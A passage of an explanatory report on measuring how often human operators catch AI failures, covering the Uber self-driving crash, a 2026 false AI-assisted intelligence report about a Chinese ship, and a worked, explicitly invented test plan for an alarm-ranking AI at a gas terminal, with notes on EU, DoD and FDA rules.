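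| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the classification, so it couldn't predict Herzberg's path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, and relied on the operator to handle emergencies. But the operator had no display or sound to indicate that the software was failing. This silent failure lasted more than five seconds, and the only evidence available to the operator was what was visible on the road.

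The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

Other people could have noticed a problem much earlier, without having to react within five seconds. Uber had put two operators in each car until the previous fall, and a second operator might have seen Herzberg or told the first to put her phone away. Managers could have found out who was using a phone by watching the videos from inside the cars, but they rarely watched them. Engineers could have staged a test with a dummy crossing outside a crosswalk.

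A good investigation can show how a company's staffing and supervision make operators more likely to miss a failure. Volvo's track experiments couldn't show this, though they did measure how many drivers failed to act. The NTSB's report can't establish how many other operators would have hit Herzberg, or how often operators in the same fleet looked up in time.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

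Failures that people catch just in time seldom become public. On September 18, 2026, CNN reported one that had occurred that spring, during the war with Iran. The article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relied on four anonymous sources. An intelligence report had falsely warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and forces prepared to intercept it.

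According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at a special operations command gave a chatbot details from a ship's cargo manifest, other public information and classified intercepts. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed troops were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

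| Who could have noticed | When | From what evidence | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst | After the chatbot's answer | The manifest and the intercepts | Not whether the analyst checked them |
| The analyst again | Before sending the report | Any claim in the report that went beyond the sources | Not whether the analyst compared them |
| People who received the report | While it circulated | The report, and the sources if they asked for them | The report caused alarm, and planning began |
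| Officials involved before the boarding | With aircraft in the air | The underlying intelligence | They found the error |

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An answer in a chat window looks like a chatbot wrote it, but once it was in the standard format of an intelligence report, readers had less reason to suspect its origin. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to ask where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

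The accounts differ on who found the error. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) mentions only officials. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) says they went back to the original data. Keating notes that CNN's article doesn't explain exactly how they discovered the error. This is the most useful missing fact for improving the process, because a routine check of sources would probably work again, whereas one official's lucky hunch might not.

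Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but nobody outside the military knows what evidence the analyst looked at. An analyst who misunderstood the manifest would need different help from one who never opened it. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that it's also unclear which checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners.

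The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions, and the ship's name, its actual cargo and the chatbot's identity remain undisclosed. The case therefore supports much weaker conclusions than the NTSB's report, which drew on recorded data and gave its investigators' reasons. It does show why testers should record who catches a failure, as well as whether anyone does, because the military caught this error but the analyst and the chatbot, tested as a team, would have failed.

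### Hindsight

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the important evidence look more obvious than it was at the time. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, gave others a false ending, and told the rest no ending. Both groups that heard an ending tended to rate it as more likely than the third group did, even though he had asked them to ignore it.

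On the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that the cause was probably outdated data in the military's AI targeting system. The military struck about 1,000 targets that day, and the people approving them didn't know beforehand which one had a fatal error. Checking only the age of the data, at five minutes per target, would have taken about 83 hours of work. This doesn't excuse the failure, since planners could have assigned more people or struck fewer targets. But the remedy has to be a check that people can carry out for every target.

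Investigators can partly correct for hindsight by asking other professionals what they would do with only the information the operator had at the time of the decision. The professionals shouldn't know the outcome. Including similar cases that ended well helps keep them from assuming that every case contains a mistake.

### Failures that people quietly catch

Investigations also give a distorted picture of how often people catch failures. Suppose analysts at one command receive 200 false answers from chatbots in a year. They discard 195 without reporting them, four get into reports that nobody acts on, and one nearly causes a battle. Investigators would hear only about the one that nearly caused a battle, although the analysts caught 97.5% of the false answers. Analysts at another command might receive two false answers and miss both, one of which nearly causes a battle. Investigators would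 hear about one incident there too, so they could not tell which command was better at catching false answers.

According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), three US senators want inspectors general to investigate the Minab strike and the incident with the ship, and to find out whether other significant failures in AI-assisted targeting went undisclosed. One of CNN's sources said similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. A full list of serious failures would be valuable, but calculating a detection rate would also require the number of false answers that analysts caught and discarded.

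Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially through a system run by NASA. Such reports are good for discovering new kinds of failure, but they can't show how often failures happen, because people choose what to report and can't report failures they never noticed.

Comparing two independent checks can sometimes give an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose two pharmacists separately review the same AI-written summaries. One finds 30 errors and the other finds 20, including 10 that the first also found. The second pharmacist therefore found a third of the errors the first found. If she found a third of all the errors, her 20 imply a total of about 60. Together the pharmacists found 40, which leaves about 20 that neither noticed.

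The calculation assumes that an error one pharmacist misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Both are likely to miss an outdated dose that looks plausible in fluent text, so the true number of unnoticed errors is probably higher than 20.

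## A worked test plan and the official requirements

An organization deciding whether to install an AI system can't wait for records from daily use, so it needs a test it can run beforehand. The example plan below is for the control room of a terminal that supplies gas to a city, and its figures are invented.

One operator per shift runs the terminal. A single fault can set off 80 alarms in ten minutes, most of them for its knock-on effects. A new AI system ranks the alarms by urgency and puts the top five on the operator's main screen, while the full list stays on a side screen. The operator can move an alarm up the list if she disagrees with its rank. If the AI ranks an urgent alarm twelfth, it appears only on the side screen.

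### Claims and comparison arms

The supplier claims that the product "improves alarm response", which is too vague to pass or fail. The testers replace it with three claims:

- When the ranking is right, operators respond to the urgent alarm in time more often than they do without the AI.
- When the AI ranks the urgent alarm too low, operators notice in time in at least 75% of cases.
- Operators reject no more than 10% of correct rankings.

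The second claim needs its own measurement because an operator can deal with an alarm without noticing that the AI was wrong. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) warns that testers can't find a team's weak points from mission outcomes alone. It recommends that they also measure what the people and machines can do and how they work together.

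The testers write 12 disturbances for the simulator, each with one urgent alarm, and divide them into three sets of four. Every operator works through one set without the AI, one with correct rankings and one with wrong rankings.

| Operators | Without AI | AI right | AI failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Set A | Set B | Set C |
| 9–16 | Set B | Set C | Set A |
| 17–24 | Set C | Set A | Set B |

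Eight operators face each disturbance in each arm, so no arm gets harder disturbances than another. Half the operators in each group start without the AI, which balances the effect of practice.

With only these disturbances, the AI would be wrong half the time, so the testers add 12 ordinary disturbances with correct rankings. The AI then fails in 4 of 20, still far more often than at the terminal. A lower rate would take more simulator time, and the 24 disturbances, at 15 minutes each, already take six hours over two days.

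### Choosing the failures

To find candidates, the testers can use a list of questions from *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025). The questions cover how often a system's output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always produces the same output. They also cover whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, how the system handles uncertain data, and how well it copes at the edge of the conditions it was designed for.

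The testers then run two years of recorded alarms through the AI to estimate how often each failure would occur.

| Failure | Times per year | Gas supply lost if missed | Evidence in the control room | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks falling pressure low because a pump stopped at the same time | 6 | 20 hours | Pressure graph | Plant it |
| Ranks a false alarm from a stuck sensor above a real one | 4 | 20 hours | A second sensor disagrees | Plant it |
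| Ranks alarms during a restart as if the terminal were running normally | 2 | 40 hours | Status board | Plant it |
| Always ranks one old compressor's alarms low | 12 | 5 hours | Full alarm list | Plant it |
| Changes the order every few seconds | 50 | 1 hour | Obvious | Leave it to an early test |
| Drops alarms from new equipment from both screens | 0.5 | 100 hours | None | Fix it before the test |
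| Screen goes blank | 3 | 2 hours | Obvious | Practice it in training |

Multiplying the second and third columns gives the hours of supply at risk each year, which are 120 for the first failure and 60 to 80 for the next three. The failure that drops alarms puts 50 hours at risk, but testing operators on it would be pointless because they have nothing to notice.

This multiplication undervalues rare disasters. If a wrong ranking during a restart could cause an explosion, it would belong in the test even if the testers expected it only once in 20 years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats rare but dangerous tasks similarly in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), its guidance on testing whether people can use a device safely.

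The supplier must not see the chosen disturbances, or it could tune the AI to them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, likewise requires an independent set of test data that developers never see.

### Training and briefing

The operators take the half-day course that the supplier will later give all staff, and are tested a week later. The FDA recommends training participants the way real users will be trained, then waiting an hour to several days before the test, because people forget some of their training. It also rules out asking participants to think aloud during the final test, since people don't do that at work.

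As in nuclear validation under NUREG-0711, everyone gets the same briefing, which says only that equipment and software can fail, and nobody who helped design the system takes part.

Each operator sees at least eight correct rankings before the first wrong one. Each of the four failures comes first for six operators. If the stuck sensor always came first, the testers couldn't tell whether people missed it because it was their first failure or because stuck sensors are hard to spot.

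### When to ask about awareness

The testers ask no questions about the situation during the six hours, because a question such as "Which alarm is most urgent?" could draw an operator's attention to the planted failure.

The freeze probes take place during an extra hour at the end of the second day, which includes four more disturbances. The simulation stops at random times, and the questions come from the same pool whether the AI is right or wrong. They cover the terminal (what will the pressure be in ten minutes?) and the AI (which alarms has it ranked too low?).

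This order protects the detection rate, but by then the operators have all faced four failures and may be watching more closely. To learn what people understand during a first failure, the testers would need a second group whose simulation freezes just as that failure appears. They couldn't count those operators in the detection rate for first failures.

Interviews come last. The testers begin with open questions about the system as a whole and then go through each error, as FDA recommends. They also ask about close calls, in which an operator made a mistake but recovered before it did harm.

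### Scoring

Engineers calculate in advance how long an operator has to respond to each urgent alarm. Software records whether she responds in time. She catches an AI failure if, within that time, she moves the alarm up the list or tells someone that the ranking is wrong. Two plant experts separately judge unclear remarks without knowing whether the ranking was right.

Suppose the test produces these results.

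| | Without AI | AI right | AI failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded to the urgent alarm in time | 79 of 96 (82%) | 90 of 96 (94%) | 62 of 96 (65%) |
| Judged the ranking wrong | – | 23 of 384 (6%) | 58 of 96 (60%) |

The 384 correct rankings include those in the ordinary disturbances. In at least four cases, operators handled the alarm without catching the AI's error. The detection rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 6%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

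### How much 96 observations are worth

If the 96 observations were independent, the detection rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. But they come from only 24 operators, and some are more careful than others. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one operator's results are. It is 0 if an operator's result on one failure doesn't help predict their result on the next, and 1 if each operator catches either all the failures or none.

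The plan assumes a correlation of 0.3. With a detection rate of 60%, an operator who caught one failure would then have a 72% chance of catching another, compared with 42% for an operator who missed one. The design effect shows how much this similarity reduces the value of the data:

design effect = 1 + (failures per operator − 1) × correlation = 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9

Dividing 96 by 1.9 leaves about 50 effective observations, which widens the margin to about 14 points. The correlation is a guess until the results are in, and if it turns out to be 0.5, the margin will be about 16 points.

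| Operators | Failures each | Observations | Effective observations | Margin at a 60% detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 20 points |
| 24 | 4 | 96 | 50 | 14 points |
| 24 | 8 | 192 | 62 | 12 points |
| 48 | 4 | 192 | 101 | 10 points |

Doubling the number of operators narrows the margin much more than doubling the number of failures each one faces. With 24 operators, the margin would not fall below about 11 points even if each faced an unlimited number of failures.

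Even a perfect score from 30 operators with one failure each would allow a true miss rate of nearly 10%. (A handy approximation for this limit is three divided by the number of independent observations.)

### First and later failures

In the invented results, operators caught 11 of 24 first failures (46%) and 47 of 72 later ones (65%). The overall rate of 60% combines the two, so it depends on how many failures the testers planted. If they had planted ten per operator and the two rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 63%. The first-failure rate is the better guide to how staff will perform after seeing the AI work well for months, and the later rate is the better guide for staff who have recently seen it fail.

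To analyze all the results together, testers can use a mixed model, which estimates the effects they want to compare while allowing for differences between people and between disturbances. For detection, it could take this form:

log-odds of catching a failure = average level + effect of first or later + effect of the kind of failure + this operator's level + this disturbance's difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of catching the failure divided by the chance of missing it. The first three terms are fixed effects, whose values the testers want to know. The last two are random effects. The model treats the 24 operators as a sample from a larger group and estimates how much people in that group vary, so it doesn't count four results from one careful operator as evidence from four people. It treats the 12 disturbances the same way. If an operator misses a run because the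 simulator breaks down, the model can still use that operator's other results.

But it can't make up for a small sample. With 24 operators, it would give only a rough estimate of how much people vary and a wide range for the 19-point difference between first and later failures.

### Pass marks fixed in advance

The testers write down the pass marks before the first run. Otherwise, a project team with a contract to sign could easily see a detection rate of 60% and find reasons why that is enough.

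The 75% comes from the terminal's existing safety study, which assumes that operators respond in time to three out of four urgent alarms. A pass mark of 75% for first failures, or 18 of 24, would be weak because a team with a true rate of 65% would reach it about one time in five. The plan therefore sets the mark at 22 of 24, which a team with a true rate of exactly 75% would reach 4% of the time. For later failures, the mark is 62 of 72, which allows for the design effect.

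The invented system fails on both. It probably passes on benefit, since correct rankings raised timely responses by 11 points, give or take about nine, and its false-alarm rate of 6% is within the limit. The supplier might offer to solve the problem with more training. The terminal shouldn't accept such a promise without new data showing that the training works, which is what FDA requires of device makers.

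Good systems can also fail under a strict pass mark. A team that really catches 90% of first failures would pass only 56% of the time. With 48 operators, the pass mark could be 42, and the same team would pass about 80% of the time. A terminal that can't find 48 operators has to decide before the test whether it would rather risk rejecting a safe system or accepting an unsafe one.

### What a cheaper test can screen out

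Finding an obvious design flaw during the full test would waste two days of 24 operators' time. The FDA recommends running formative evaluations earlier, which can use mock-ups and a few participants, including company employees. It warns that if a company skips this step and then finds flaws in its final test, that test is in effect a formative evaluation.

For the terminal, six operators could spend a morning reviewing recordings of the four failures. The testers would tell them that each ranking is wrong and give them two minutes to find out why. If most can't find the evidence, the display needs to be improved before anyone measures how often unwarned operators notice the failures. The same session would show whether people can read a ranking that changes every few seconds.

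Six people are enough to find common problems. A problem that affects a third of operators has a 91% chance of appearing at least once, while one that affects 5% has only a 26% chance. A morning spent looking for errors also can't show how closely people check when they don't expect any.

Larwood and colleagues want to start even earlier, when the system is only a design. Engineers draw every point at which the person and the machine exchange information, list how each exchange could fail, and trace the causes and consequences. In an invented air traffic example, a controller takes too long to understand the landing order an AI proposes. From then on, she may ignore the AI or follow its proposals without understanding them. The method helps testers choose which failures to plant, but Larwood and colleagues don't test whether it predicts which failures people miss.

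Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, propose using computer simulations to compare ways of dividing work between people and AI. In their simulation, a drone scans the roads through a minefield for an unmanned ground vehicle. A person or an AI classifies each road as clear or not, and one of them chooses the route. In some versions a person must approve the AI's classifications, in others the person can veto the AI's route, and in another the AI overrules the person when it is much more confident.

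Changing only this division of work significantly changed the results, although the AI's technical performance stayed the same. Some arrangements produced results outside the range between those of the person alone and the AI alone. Enlarging the map without changing the density of mines also changed the relative performance of some arrangements.

This simulation used rules in a program to represent people. One rule made the simulated person trust the AI more after each correct decision and less after the vehicle hit a mine. Testers can use such a model to predict what follows if people behave this way, but they still need real operators to find out whether people do. For the terminal, a simulation could help decide whether the AI should rank every alarm or only those the operator hasn't dealt with after a minute. The chosen design would still have to go through the full test.

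### Retesting after an update

The supplier plans to update the AI every month. The terminal could not afford a full test each time, and it would soon run out of operators who had never encountered a planted failure. It could share the testing with other terminals that use the same system, but it also needs a rule for when to retest.

The first step requires no operators. The testers run the old and new versions on 1,000 recorded disturbances and examine every case where their rankings differ. Suppose the old version was wrong on 40, and the new one corrects 25 of these but makes five new errors. The error rate has halved, from 4% to 2%, but a quarter of the remaining errors are new to the operators.

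| Result of the update or audit | What the terminal does |
|---|---|
| The display or the operators' duties change | Repeats the affected parts of the test with new operators |
| The comparison reveals a new kind of serious error | Plants that error in a test with new operators before release |
| Rankings improve, with no new kind of error | Releases the update and plants a few failures in routine training within six months |
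| A monthly audit finds that the error rate has doubled | Has operators use the full list until engineers find the cause |

The third row guards against operators checking less as the AI becomes more accurate.

The US Department of Defense manual supports rules of this kind by requiring program managers to set criteria in advance for what will trigger new operational tests after a system enters service. At a 2022 workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), Jane Pinelis of the Pentagon's AI office described a shift from one big test at the end to smaller, more frequent ones. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a University of Maryland report on a 2021 workshop, also recommends testing the person and the machine as one system throughout its life.

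### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often that oversight works. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must enable those people to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

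The article sets no detection rate and no test method, so a supplier could perhaps argue that a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button are enough for the terminal. The 24 operators might have all three and still miss half of their first failures. The word "effectively" in the article gives a regulator some room to ask for evidence.

Its one concrete rule about checking is that when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. If two checkers work independently and each catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%. If their results have a correlation of 0.3, because both find the same faces hard to tell apart, they catch about 77%.

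*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act also divides responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between providers and the organizations that use their systems. For example, the alarm system's supplier controls the display, while the terminal influences how tired its operators are and decides what other work they have to do.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, now in force, postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Annex III covers critical infrastructure, so the December 2027 date probably applies to the gas terminal. For AI built into regulated products, the law firm Cuatrecasas gives August 2, 2028.

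### US defense testing

The Pentagon comes closest to requiring testers to measure how well users detect AI failures. Under the 2024 manual, operational testers must evaluate "the user's ability to recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" and how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it operates outside the conditions it was designed for. Every program must state in its test strategy how it will evaluate the human-machine team.

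Testers could hardly meet the first requirement without observing people during AI failures. But the manual doesn't specify how many failures or operators they need, whether the failures should be silent, or what result is good enough, so a program could report only that three experienced operators handled one obvious fault well. According to CSIAC (2025), a defense information center, manuals set requirements and guidebooks explain how to meet them. But the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier, developmental stage.

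The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot like the one behind the false report about the Chinese ship.

### The FDA's guidance

The FDA asks device makers to observe users' mistakes but doesn't ask for a detection rate. Its 2016 guidance recommends a final test in which at least 15 people from each user group perform every task where an error could cause serious harm. The maker must define success for each task beforehand. It then looks for the cause of every error, and the results should show no serious errors that a better design could prevent.

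If a maker counts recognizing a wrong AI output as one of these critical tasks, the test should include wrong outputs. The guidance's section on final testing is written for devices in general and doesn't include this instruction.

A test with 15 people is better suited to finding problems than to measuring rates. A problem that affects one user in five has a 96% chance of appearing at least once. But if all 15 people caught a wrong output, the true miss rate could still be 18%.

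FDA revised this guidance in August 2026, but its central framework stayed the same, according to the consultancy Research Collective. A separate guidance, final since May, helps device makers decide what evidence to submit. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions* that a device with critical tasks no longer automatically needs test results in its application. Whether it needs them also depends on how long people have used similar designs safely, how complex the device is and how well existing measures control the risk.

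The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which isn't in force, has an appendix on evaluating usability. Henry and Forton (2026), who work for a human factors consultancy, describe it as covering usability for the human-AI team.

The requirements probably leave a gap when makers update an AI function. Ballard Spahr reports that, since August 2025, final guidance has explained how makers can agree on a plan with FDA and then make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. For changes that do need an application, one of the first questions in the May guidance is whether the change affects the user interface, users, uses, setting, training or labeling. A maker could answer no if only the model's accuracy had improved. However, Research Collective notes that the revised definition of a user interface includes "device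 logic", so FDA might answer yes. The answer could determine whether anyone checks that nurses still catch the new model's errors.
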